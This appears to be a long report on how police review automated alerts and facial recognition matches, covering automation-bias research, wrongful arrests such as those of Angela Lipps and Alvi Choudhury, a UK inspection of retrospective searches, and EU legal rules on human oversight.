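Human review helps more when the officer and the tool make different mistakes. Suppose a tool sends 100 alerts and 20 are wrong. If the officer would make the same mistake on four of the 20, the officer can still catch up to 16. But if the officer and the tool both learned from the force's past arrests, they might share 15 of the mistakes, which leaves at most five for the officer to catch. In the pistol case, an analyst who already believes that the detectives' suspect has a second account will find an alert about that account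 convincing, but the analyst's agreement adds little to the evidence.

### Professionals and the public

Most of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without it tested experts on tasks from their own field. The evidence was much weaker in studies that did find automation bias among experts doing their real tasks. Several of the other studies that found it paid online workers to judge matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they have little reason to check the AI's advice.

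Military cadets also did better than the public in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), in which participants had to identify something with help from an AI system. On easy trials where the AI's advice was wrong, cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for other factors. Participants' beliefs about AI and experience with it had no clear effect. The gap may be due to military training, but it may also be because West Point selects its cadets or because they took the test more seriously.

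Other experiments, however, show that professional experience does not make people immune to suggestion. Stewart and Kukucka describe one in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. They also cite a 2019 study in which misleading background information influenced experienced crime scene investigators and students equally at a mock crime scene. Neither experiment involved advice from software, but an alert is also a kind of suggestion.

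There is very little direct evidence about the staff who handle police alerts. Woodhams and colleagues observed six crime analysts, who mostly checked the tool's suggestions, but the study did not report whether the analysts reached the right answers. The Dutch officers chose between two places on a map. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested retired police officers and members of the public, who chose areas to patrol with help from a mock AI assistant. Explanations increased the retired officers' trust in the assistant without improving their decisions. None of these experiments asked serving staff to discard an alert, join it to a case or open a new case when the researchers knew the right answer.

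### Why people rely too much or too little

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that psychologists trace automation bias to individual, motivational and organisational causes as well as to the tool's design. Four explanations seem especially relevant to police work, though the evidence for them varies widely.

Workload is the most obvious influence on deference. A busy officer has less time to check an alert and may accept the tool's answer instead. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, participants changed their first answer on 17.7% of face pairs when they saw the faces for two seconds, compared with 14.8% when they had ten seconds. Much of this increase probably happened because their first answers were worse at two seconds and so conflicted with the system's more often. Time pressure did not significantly increase how often they accepted the system's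 errors, but each participant saw only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. An earlier version with an easier set of faces found no significant effect of time pressure.

There is better evidence that effort affects whether people correct a tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. Police software could create the same incentive if an officer can forward an alert with one click but has to write a paragraph to discard it. If discarding an alert takes one click and opening a case takes an hour of forms, officers have an incentive to ignore good alerts.

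Hua's participants also deferred more when they were unsure. They switched to the system's answer on about 30% of pairs when their first answer was a guess, but on only 7% when they felt sure. These rates were almost the same whether the system was right or wrong. Participants used their own confidence to decide when to defer, which is reasonable if confidence tracks accuracy, but it did so only loosely, since their "definite" first answers were right 74% of the time.

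Trust learned from experience is a second explanation. People stop checking a tool that has been right many times, and then miss its errors. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias appears mainly in fields such as aviation, where staff have used highly reliable systems for years. The officers in their experiment saw a mock system three times at most, so it could not show the effect of long use. In earlier research summarised by Hua and colleagues, almost half of the people who did not trust a face recognition system at first said after using it that it had helped them. The system was accurate, so their increased trust was justified.

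The same process can lead people to rely on a tool too little, as with the analyst who stops reading alerts after forty about toy guns. Howard and colleagues raise a similar possibility at borders, where most travellers whom the software fails to match probably have an innocent explanation. Staff might get used to overruling the software and wave through an impostor. This is a plausible prediction, not a finding. Many police tools send mostly false positives, but most of the experiments above used tools that were usually right or labels that were right half the time, and none had participants work through a long run of mostly wrong alerts.

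Experience with AI in general may also affect trust. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about imaginary national security decisions. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to use it. People with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The 2026 study of West Point cadets found no clear effect of experience, so a force should not assume that officers who know more about AI will rely on it correctly.

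Learned trust could also stop people from looking for what a tool has missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that users in aviation and monitoring tasks have overlooked problems that an older automated system failed to flag. The face-matching experiments did not test this, because participants had to judge every pair, even those the tool left unresolved. They therefore provide little evidence about an analyst who never sees the advert for a real gun because it scored 0.66.

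The third explanation is diffused responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible because others share the decision. An analyst may forward a weak alert believing that the detectives will check it, while the detectives assume that the analyst already has. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) provides indirect support. Volunteers who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. This shows that a sense of responsibility can reduce over-reliance, but not that an AI tool weakens that sense.

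Responsibility can also make people defer to the tool if they expect more blame for overriding it than for following it. Selten and colleagues cite research on similar crime prediction systems in two countries. Dutch police treated theirs as a "helping hand", while German officers could less easily depart from the system's recommendations. An officer with less freedom to depart from a recommendation may follow it without believing it. This looks the same as automation bias to an observer, but better knowledge of the tool's error rate would not change it.

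The last explanation is that a precise confidence score can make a weak match look scientific. The evidence that such a score changes the final decision is mixed. Fingerprint examiners favoured the candidates at the top of a reordered list. Stewart and Kukucka's random scores changed how similar people thought the faces were, but not whom they accused. The lowest score in that experiment was 84, which participants may have considered high enough to justify an accusation, so a test with scores of 98 and 40 might well give a different result.

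### An experiment with counter-terrorism analysts

A new experiment could help explain the role of responsibility. The College of Policing's *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts* (2026) lists a master's project at Brunel University of London that began in July 2026. The project is recruiting people who work or have worked in law enforcement or intelligence, including analysts, fraud investigators and counter-terrorism staff, for a ten-minute online survey.

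Participants read about a possible terrorism suspect on three successive screens, because real analysts rarely receive all their information at once. The case contains five potential warning signs: online searches, financial behaviour, associates, travel and purchases. Each has a plausible innocent explanation, and none resolves the case. A control group decides from this information alone. Four other groups also see a simulated AI risk score, the model's accuracy as a percentage, and a suggested action. Participants then explain their reasoning.

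The project also concerns how much responsibility analysts feel when an AI system seems to have settled the question for them. According to the College of Policing's listing, no previous study has examined this. The project was due to finish in September 2026, but the listing gives no results.

If people who see the score make different decisions from the control group, the experiment will show that a risk score can influence professionals in an ambiguous case. If they also feel less responsible, that will be the direct evidence of diffused responsibility that earlier research lacks. The experiment can't show whether the AI made their decisions worse, because the case has no right answer, so following the score could be either over-reliance or sensible use.

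The experiment is also small. It needs at least 120 responses, or about 24 per group. A comparison between two groups of that size would have a good chance of detecting only a large effect, such as a rise from 50% to about 86% in the share of people who want to investigate the suspect. Even with all four AI groups combined, the share would have to rise to about 80%. If the researcher finds no difference, a smaller but important effect could still exist. Participants also make only one decision, in an anonymous survey, and face no consequences for a mistake, so an analyst's sense of responsibility for a real suspect could be quite different.

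## Where reliance on alerts has gone wrong

Wrong answers in those experiments harmed nobody, but police have arrested innocent people after wrong matches. Court papers and news reports trace some of these decisions from the search to the release. Angela Lipps, Jalil Richardson and Alvi Choudhury all became suspects through facial recognition searches that police had requested. In each case, police linked the wrong person to a real crime.

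### Bank fraud in Fargo

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a bank fraud scheme across several cities. The neighbouring West Fargo department ran a search with Clearview AI, a commercial system with more than 60 billion images scraped from websites and social media. According to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*, Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said the search had found a potential suspect with "similar features" to Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee who said she had never flown or been to North Dakota.

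Zibolski said Fargo police then took further steps "independent of AI" to help identify the suspect. Nobody from the department contacted Lipps before her arrest. Steps taken without AI can still depend on its match. If a detective looks up more photographs of the woman the software found and decides she resembles the suspect, for example, the detective has mostly repeated the software's comparison by eye.

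Police arrested Lipps in July 2025. She spent almost four months in a Tennessee jail as a fugitive, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), and more time in custody in North Dakota. Her lawyer, Jay Greenwood, then found from her bank records that she was buying things in Tennessee at the time of the frauds (Gall, *Innocent grandmother spends more than 5 months in jail for AI error*, 2026). The records placed her more than 1,200 miles away, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*. She went free in December. The purchases were not conclusive on their own, because somebody else could have used her card, but they were already on record when police decided to arrest her.

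The Fargo police changed their explanation. On 18 March 2026, MPR News' *Fargo crime suspect says AI face recognition software failed* (2026) reported that the police said the arrest was based on more than the software and that they had used the right safeguards. Six days later, Zibolski apologised at a press conference, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). A later Reason headline suggests that he apologised for the mistakes but not to Lipps herself. Travis Stefonowicz, a later interim chief, told A&E that the initial investigation "could have been more complete" and that the department had adopted a formal policy on facial recognition.

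Because of a failure in the handover, Zibolski, who headed the department that acted on the lead, still thought eight months after the arrest that it had come from a state database. He learned only the week before his apology that it came from West Fargo's AI software.

The source of the images affects how strong a match is as evidence. People in a state's own records usually have some connection with that state, while Clearview's pictures can come from anywhere. Even if the software wrongly matched only one pair of different people in a billion, a search of 60 billion images would produce about 60 false matches. An investigator who knew this would have had good reason to ask whether a woman from Tennessee had been in Fargo at all.

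### A stolen car in Jacksonville

A man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car in a supermarket car park. When he tried to register it, he learned that it had been reported stolen on 2 April 2025. The seller had given him a fake Georgia identity card. An investigator ran the card's photo and a still from the car park's video through facial recognition. The search matched Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, at 85%, according to the San Antonio Observer's *Florida Police Used AI to Jail A Black Man*. Two eyewitnesses also identified him.

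Police arrested Richardson at his home, about 400 miles from the car park. He says no investigator contacted him beforehand or tried to find out whether he had been in Florida. In Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*, he said that after his extradition he spent nearly three months in jail and lost his home and job. A later report from the station gives the time in jail as more than 50 days. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case.

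The State Attorney's Office gave the official defence, telling Action News Jax that the 85% match and the two eyewitnesses were enough for probable cause. This makes them sound like three separate pieces of evidence against Richardson. If the 85% was a similarity score, as such figures usually are, it did not mean an 85% chance that he was the seller. The photograph on a fake identity card also may not show the person who carries it. The eyewitnesses seem to be stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how Richardson came to be in front of them.

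### A burglary in Milton Keynes

Thames Valley Police compared an image of a burglar filmed in Milton Keynes with the custody photographs on the Police National Database. The search returned Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer in Southampton, roughly 100 miles away. His solicitor, Gould (2026), writes in *Big Brother Can't Watch What He Can't See* that the photograph came from an earlier arrest that never led to a charge.

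Police training and guidance require a trained user and the investigating officer to compare the images by eye, as Jones told Parliament. If Thames Valley Police followed this procedure, two people looked at Choudhury's photograph and accepted the match.

In January 2026 officers from a different force, Hampshire Constabulary, handcuffed Choudhury at his home. He had been working at the time of the burglary and had never visited Milton Keynes, but he told Prospect (*The rise of facial recognition policing*) that the officers were not interested. He spent nearly ten hours in custody, much of it waiting for Thames Valley officers to arrive. When they showed him the picture of the suspect, he asked whether it looked anything like him, and by his account they laughed because it looked so unlike him. *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, by Wilding and Booth,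 describes the suspect as looking ten years younger than Choudhury. The officers released him at about 2am.

Thames Valley Police apologised for the arrest, according to the BBC's *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing*. In a letter to Choudhury, the force accepted that bias in the technology might have caused the arrest. But it denied racial profiling, on the grounds that officers had assessed the images themselves beforehand. People of Color in Tech (2026) also reported that the force considered this human assessment a deciding factor.

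That assessment is hard to reconcile with the officers' laughter. The burglar's picture may have looked more like Choudhury's custody photograph than like Choudhury in person, since the custody photograph was from an earlier arrest and may have shown a younger man. The Hampshire officers were the first to see his face as it was in January, and comparing it with the burglar's picture at the door might have quickly ended the matter. But they were making the arrest for another force and may not have had the picture.

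The force's answer also does not rule out bias. If the software is more likely to return the wrong person for some ethnic groups, as the National Physical Laboratory's test found at low thresholds, officers will see more wrong candidates from those groups. Even if officers judge each pair of photographs fairly, they may still approve some of these candidates because they look similar to the person sought.

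### Why a second person's agreement adds so little

Facial recognition finds people who look like the person in the probe image. When it finds the wrong person, that person is usually a lookalike, so an officer or witness who compares the two will often see a resemblance too. Their agreement is weak corroboration because it depends on the same similarity that produced the match.

The arrest of Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old from Fort Myers, Florida, shows how a face-search match can affect a later photo line-up. Police suspected a man of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance photographs through a face search, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked his photograph from a line-up of several people's pictures. According to the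 ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, Jacksonville Beach police got a warrant using only the match and the worker's statement, and the face search had made the line-up unreliable.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the suspect is the offender, and that a witness would pick the offender's photograph from a line-up 60% of the time. An innocent suspect found through a phone record has no special resemblance to the offender, so the witness might pick him 10% of the time. An innocent suspect found by a face search looks like the offender, so the witness might pick him 45% of the time. If the suspect came from the phone record, a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by 6 (60 divided by 10), which raises the chance that he is the offender from 25% to about 67%. If he came from the face search, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.33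 (60 divided by 45), which raises the chance to about 31%.

| Chance that the suspect is the offender | Found through a phone record | Found by a face search |
|---|---|---|
| Before any witness | 25% | 25% |
| After one witness picks him | 67% | 31% |
| After two witnesses pick him | 92% | 37% |

Two witnesses would justify a lot of confidence in a suspect found through the phone record, but they add little when the suspect came from the face match. The table also does not account for witnesses influencing each other, which would make the second pick even weaker evidence.

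Evidence unrelated to a suspect's face can greatly change the chance that he is the offender. Suppose police check the bank records of the man with a 37% chance and find purchases made hundreds of miles away at the time of the crime. If they would find such purchases for half of innocent suspects but only one in 50 guilty ones, the chance that he is the offender falls to about 2%.

A visual check is still useful because a reviewer can reject a candidate who looks clearly different. An old scar that is missing from the suspect's face, or a ten-year gap in age, is strong evidence against a match. A force that asks its officers only whether two faces look alike therefore learns more when they answer no than when they answer yes.

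In Dillon's case, a sergeant described the result as "a 93% match on facial features", according to Hoodline's *AI Mix Up in Jacksonville Beach Slaps Pinellas Sheriff* (2026), which cites court filings. The lawsuit accuses the detective of treating this as a near-certain identification. Dillon's lawyers also allege that officers did not tell the judge about the restaurant's ordering records or about plate-reader data that showed no trace of him. The plate-reader data would be fairly weak evidence in his favour, since he could have travelled in another car, but a judge needs to see such evidence to weigh the case against a suspect properly.

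The sergeant, the detective and the judge each knew less about the search than the previous person in the chain. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) names the Jacksonville Beach officer who led the investigation as the person who swore the warrant affidavit. A separate agency, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, had the access to the software.

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that Dillon told police he had been more than 300 miles away, but they relied on the match to discount his alibi. An alibi is one of the best ways to test a match, but it can't serve as a test if police use the match to reject it. The case against him ended after further investigation showed that police had arrested the wrong man. Much of this account comes from Dillon's side of a lawsuit, so the omissions from the warrant application remain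 allegations.

### What inspectors found in England and Wales

An inspection of retrospective facial recognition by His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) gives better evidence of how common these habits are than individual cases do. Inspectors visited the National Crime Agency, British Transport Police and six of the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales, including the Met, in March and April 2026. HMICFRS published the findings that November.

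Experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a facial recognition match, but less experienced ones often did not, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Some of them did not know that a result was intelligence rather than evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the technology so heavily that they took "inappropriate investigative action". Big Brother Watch says some officers treated the software's scores as entirely accurate and made no follow-up inquiries.

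Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reported that the less experienced investigators were also more likely to request searches, so the investigators who received results most often understood them least. Guidance and training mostly went to the operators who run the searches, although investigators decide whether to arrest somebody.

Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their searches. The National Police Chiefs' Council's figures show how many did.

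| Audit result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Audited the correct number | 2 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the Police National Database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

The rows add up to 43, the number of forces in England and Wales, so each force apparently appears once. If so, 12 forces audited at least as much as they had to, and 31 either did not or could not show that they had. Some of the 22 forces in the last row may have carried out audits without reporting them properly.

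Auditing 1% of searches can also miss problems in a small force. Police make more than 300,000 search requests a year. Two forces made over 25,000 each between April 2025 and March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000. Suppose one search in a hundred leads to an unjustified step, such as an arrest without further inquiries. A force with 1,000 searches would audit ten and have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, compared with 8% for a force that audited 250 of its 25,000 searches.

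Auditors also need good records. In its summary of the inspection, Big Brother Watch warns that forces do not record how they use the technology, so a person could become a suspect without a documented reason. In separate audits, the UK's data protection regulator rated Greater Manchester Police "limited" for retrospective searches, partly because the force had no policy for searching the national database, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

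Inspectors found that police searches still included some custody images that should have been deleted, which increases the number of innocent people a search can return. A related problem is that police can keep custody photographs, such as Choudhury's, indefinitely, while the law strictly limits how long they can keep DNA and fingerprints.

The government had asked the inspectors to find out whether the software's bias had affected anyone. From the available evidence, they could not establish with certainty whether it had contributed to a wrongful arrest, but this does not clear the software. Thames Valley Police had already accepted that bias might have played a part in one arrest. To go further, an inspector would need to know why the software selected Choudhury's photograph over 19 million others.

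The inspection also found signs that police may use the technology too little. Forces often lacked the information to judge how much it contributed to investigations, and inspectors took this as a sign that forces might not be getting its full benefit. In 2025 the same inspectorate had urged police to use facial recognition more, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* calls it a valuable and proportionate tool when police use it appropriately. It can identify missing or dead people as well as suspects, and it has reduced the need to publish pictures in media appeals.

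Inspectors made 16 recommendations. Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that work was already under way in the areas the recommendations covered and that results were "investigative leads, not evidence". The inspectors had found no disagreement with that rule among police leaders, but some investigators did not know it.

### A survey of database users

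A Home Office survey published at the same time suggests that some licensed users do not know the rule either. About a third of the 779 Police National Database users surveyed wrongly thought that a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year.

Only 13% of eligible users responded to the survey (779 people), so about 6,000 were eligible. About a third of the respondents, or 260 people, were wrong or unsure about the rule. The share among all eligible users could be anywhere from about 4%, if every non-respondent knew the rule, to about 91%, if none did. The true figure is very unlikely to be near either end, but the survey alone can't narrow the range. Users interested in the technology may have been more likely to respond, in which case a third is too low. Users with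 complaints about their training may also have been more likely to respond, which could make it too high.

The survey also covers database users rather than investigators, many of whom receive results without ever running a search. It therefore provides little direct evidence of how well an ordinary detective understands a match. The inspection covers detectives but gives no percentage. Together they show that the misunderstanding exists in both groups, but not how widespread it is in either.

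### A count of wrongful arrests is not a rate

Published counts of wrongful arrests in the US vary. Tom's Hardware described Lipps as at least the ninth American case. CBS News referred to more than a dozen in recent years, and Dillon's lawyers referred to more than two dozen since 2019, according to News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026). None of these counts is a rate, which researchers could calculate only if they knew how many arrests followed a match and how many of those were of the wrong person.

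In the UK, Big Brother Watch lists two wrongful arrests, those of Choudhury and a roofer from Harlesden in London whose case reached court. Dividing two by 300,000 searches a year gives a risk of one in 150,000, which is far too low because most searches do not lead to an arrest and the two cases are only the ones that became public. If one wrongful arrest in ten comes to light, two known cases would mean about 20 in all.

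Some people never learn that software played a part in their arrest. Choudhury at first blamed racism for his arrest, and learned about the face match a week later, after he had complained. Someone who accepted the police's explanation and didn't complain would not appear in any count of these cases.

Known cases also tend to involve people with unusually good alibis. Lipps, Richardson, Choudhury and Dillon were all far from the crime. An innocent man who was home alone two streets from a burglary has no record of a distant purchase to support his alibi, and a face match may seem more convincing because he lives nearby. His arrest would probably be harder to recognise as a mistake, and he might be convicted.

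However, some of these arrests might have happened without the software. Witnesses and officers also misidentify people without its help, so counting the errors that involve facial recognition does not show whether the technology has increased the total number of errors.

### The arrests and identifications that police credit to the tools

Police have much longer lists of successes. In London, officers arrested more than 1,300 suspects with the help of live facial recognition between January 2024 and September 2025, according to the New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* (2026) reported that West Yorkshire Police made 29 arrests during 17 deployments in Bradford from February to August 2026. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes Phillip Thompson, who admitted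 burgling 79 properties after a retrospective search identified him. In another case, a search produced a name within ten minutes and police arrested a man within a day, allowing them to protect the victim.

An arrest total can understate or overstate what a tool achieved. At Manchester's Caribbean Carnival in August 2026, a live system raised 34 alerts and police made 11 arrests. The other alerts included some for registered sex offenders, whose conditions officers checked, and for people allegedly known to carry knives. The system also found a missing child. Police reported no misidentifications, so about two-thirds of the alerts were apparently right without leading to an arrest. But as in the Holyhead trial, there were too few alerts to establish a low error rate.

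For retrospective searches, forces often count matches instead of arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Retrospective facial recognition equality impact assessment* reports 7,745 searches in the first half of 2025, of which 3,147 (41%) led to a match that staff passed to an investigator. For sexual offences, the share was 32%. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found a share of only about 2% in Scotland. The Met may have had better images or a more suitable database, or counted matches more generously, since its search is unlikely to be 20 times as good. Neither percentage measures how many of the matches were right.

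Mike Neville, a former Met detective, used a freedom of information request to ask how many suspects the force identifies with facial recognition. Between April 2024 and March 2025, the Met received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects and identified 10,431 of them. Facial recognition accounted for 2,126 of these identifications, or about 20%, and people made the rest. Neville, who founded a police unit of officers with an exceptional memory for faces, asked why the money goes into technology rather than staff.

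His figures show that the Met still depends heavily on people, but not whether officers or software are the better investment. The software may have identified suspects whom nobody at the Met had encountered, or it may have been used on the easy images while officers worked on the blurred ones. To compare them fairly, the Met would have to give both the same images and record the hours, correct identifications and mistakes.

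The Met's figures also don't cover what happened after a match reached an investigator. Of the 3,147 matches that staff passed on, some presumably led detectives to the wrong person, and some correct ones were presumably never acted on. To count both kinds of error, the Met would have to record what each investigator did with the match and what later inquiries established about the person in the photograph.

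## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Most laws on human review apply only to decisions that affect a person legally or in some similarly serious way. An arrest is clearly such a decision. It is less clear whether an analyst's decision to add a flagged item to a case or open a new one also counts. If it does, the law protects the person from that moment; otherwise, protection may not begin until officers arrive at their door.

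### Whether joining or opening counts as a decision

The pistol seller's legal position does not change when the analyst adds his advert to the detectives' file. He keeps his property and may never learn that police looked at him. To arrest him or search his home, officers need separate grounds, which a supervisor or judge can then examine. If every file entry counted as a decision, police might have to tell people about automated entries, and a gun dealer who received such a notice would hide the guns.

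Opening a case can change what police may do to someone. In Germany, a person under formal investigation becomes an accused (*Beschuldigter*), with the right to silence and to a lawyer, but police may also photograph and fingerprint the accused by force if the case requires it. An FBI agent who moves from an assessment to a preliminary investigation can use more intrusive methods. Secret surveillance interferes with a person's privacy even if they never find out.

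There is also a practical argument for starting review before a case reaches a judge. By the time of an arrest, it may be hard to tell how much of the case came from software. In Robert Dillon's case in Florida, the judge knew less about the face search than the officers did, and a review that starts with the judge comes too late to correct this.

EU and UK legislation does not expressly say whether opening a file or joining an existing case counts as a serious effect on the person concerned. The answer probably depends on what normally happens next. If the analyst opens a file only to look up a deactivation certificate, the effect on the seller is slight. If adding the alert to the detectives' case means that a surveillance team starts following the seller that afternoon, the effect is serious, even though somebody else signs the surveillance authorisation.

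Even when joining an investigation or opening a new one counts as a decision, most of these laws apply only if software makes that decision without real human involvement. An analyst who reads the advert, checks the records and then opens a case has made the decision personally, but that may not be true of one who clicks "approve" on forty alerts in a row.

### European rules on police decisions

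Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National law may authorise exceptions, but must at least give people the right to obtain human intervention. The article does not specify how much a human reviewer must do before a decision stops being solely automated.

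The EU's AI Act goes into more detail for tools it classes as high-risk, which include live and retrospective facial recognition. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop a tool, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The reviewer must be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the police force must give this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Time is not on that list, but a force that allows ten seconds per match would struggle to show that it supports its reviewers.

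Article 14 also contains a two-person rule for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces). The force may take no "action or decision" based on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. That wording is broad enough to include joining an existing investigation or opening a new one, so for face matches the rule applies whether or not those steps have legal effect. But the rule does not apply to police where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A government could therefore remove the check for police, even though wrong matches do some of their worst damage in police work.

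Under Article 26(10), police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of a retrospective search. They generally also need approval from a judge or an independent authority to search for a suspect, but not for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. An EU force that searched for the Milton Keynes burglar, as Thames Valley Police did, would probably qualify for this exception.

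The word "solely" in Article 26(10) also leaves a gap, because the article doesn't require corroboration. If an officer compares the two photographs and agrees with the software, the force can argue that its decision wasn't based on the output alone. But the officer's opinion depends on the same resemblance that produced the match.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, took effect six days earlier and postponed them.

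| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive, limits on solely automated decisions | May 2018 |
| AI Act, no adverse decision based solely on a live biometric match | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for new police tools | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for high-risk tools that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

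A force that starts using a face-search tool in November 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply, while one that starts in December must comply at once. This gives forces a reason to buy early. The amending regulation also weakened the general duty to train staff. Organisations must support their staff's "AI literacy" but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

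### Police tools outside the high-risk rules

Many tools that send alerts may never come under Article 14. The AI Act's list of high-risk police uses includes evaluating the reliability of evidence and profiling people during an investigation. The European Commission's original proposal also included crime analytics, software that searches large datasets for patterns. According to *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law*, legislators later removed this category, and such tools now fall mostly under voluntary standards.

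A tool on the list can also be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only does a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. The provider judges this itself before selling the tool. The provider of the pistol tool could argue that the tool assesses adverts rather than people and only prepares work for an analyst. A critic could reply that it profiles sellers by comparing how they write and photograph their goods. If the provider's view prevails, an analyst could add a man to a gun investigation without the safeguards in Article 14.

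Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias makes these exceptions unsafe, because people may over-rely on a tool that is only supposed to support them. Riehle (2026) reports in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which interviewed developers and users of AI, also warned that a broad reading of the exceptions could let police tools with serious effects avoid the stricter rules.

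### The passenger-data ruling

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on human review of automated matches in June 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). A Belgian human rights group had challenged the collection of passenger name records, the booking details airlines hold, such as names, routes and payment methods. Airlines send these records to a national unit, where software compares them with police databases and with criteria that are supposed to indicate terrorism or serious crime. EU law requires a staff member to review each match individually before police act on it.

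According to figures before the court, reviewers in 2018 and 2019 found that the software had wrongly flagged at least five out of six of the people it identified. Without the reviewers, police would have received those people's names too.

These figures are some of the best evidence that human review can remove large numbers of errors, but they include only the errors reviewers noticed. Some of the remaining matches may also have been wrong, and reviewers may have cleared a few people who were planning crimes. The reviewers were also trained staff whose whole job was to check matches, so the figures are a poor guide to how a busy detective will treat a match.

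The court required reviewers to examine each match using clear, objective criteria, so that two reviewers would treat the same passenger alike. The unit must document its work so that others can check whether it acted lawfully. It must not pass a match to the police if the review finds nothing to support a reasonable suspicion. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must give preference to the reviewer's result where appropriate.

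The ruling supports the view that the law can protect people before an arrest. The unit's staff decide whether to send a name to the police, but do not arrest anybody themselves. Their decision resembles the analyst's choice between discarding the pistol advert and sending it to the detectives.

The ruling does not directly cover the advert, because the duty to review each match comes from the directive on passenger data, and no equivalent directive exists for gun adverts or number plates. The court also worried about the scale of the system, which examined nearly everyone who flew, most of whom were under no suspicion. A lawyer could compare that system to a tool that scans every advert on a marketplace, but it would be harder to compare it to a detective requesting a single face search.

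The court also barred self-learning systems that can change their criteria without human intervention or review. It reasoned that nobody might be able to understand why such a system had flagged a particular passenger, which would make the review pointless and deprive the passenger of an effective way to challenge the result in court. This ban rests on the directive's requirement that criteria be "pre-determined", so it is unclear whether it would prevent police from using a neural network for crime linkage. A network that stops learning before police use it cannot change its own criteria, but an analyst may still be unable to explain its scores.

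### The credit-score ruling

In December 2023 the same court decided a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. The company argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

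Accepting SCHUFA's argument would have left borrowers without protection, because the company denied making a decision and the lender did not know how the company had calculated the score. Police alerts can create the same gap in protection. In Fargo, the police chief did not know which system had produced the lead on Angela Lipps, because another department had run the search.

If the ruling applied to police, an alert could itself count as the decision when analysts nearly always follow such alerts. A court would then no longer need to decide whether the analyst's step of joining an existing investigation or opening a new one was serious enough on its own, provided that serious consequences followed and the software had largely determined them.

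Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling broadly. In their view, a decision can be automated even if the person responsible has full power to depart from the score. A company or public body could therefore comply with the AI Act's rules on oversight and still make a decision that counts as automated under data protection law.

But the ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, which doesn't apply when police process data to investigate crime. The Law Enforcement Directive has similar wording, so a court might extend the same interpretation to it. National law can also authorise automated police decisions if it provides safeguards.

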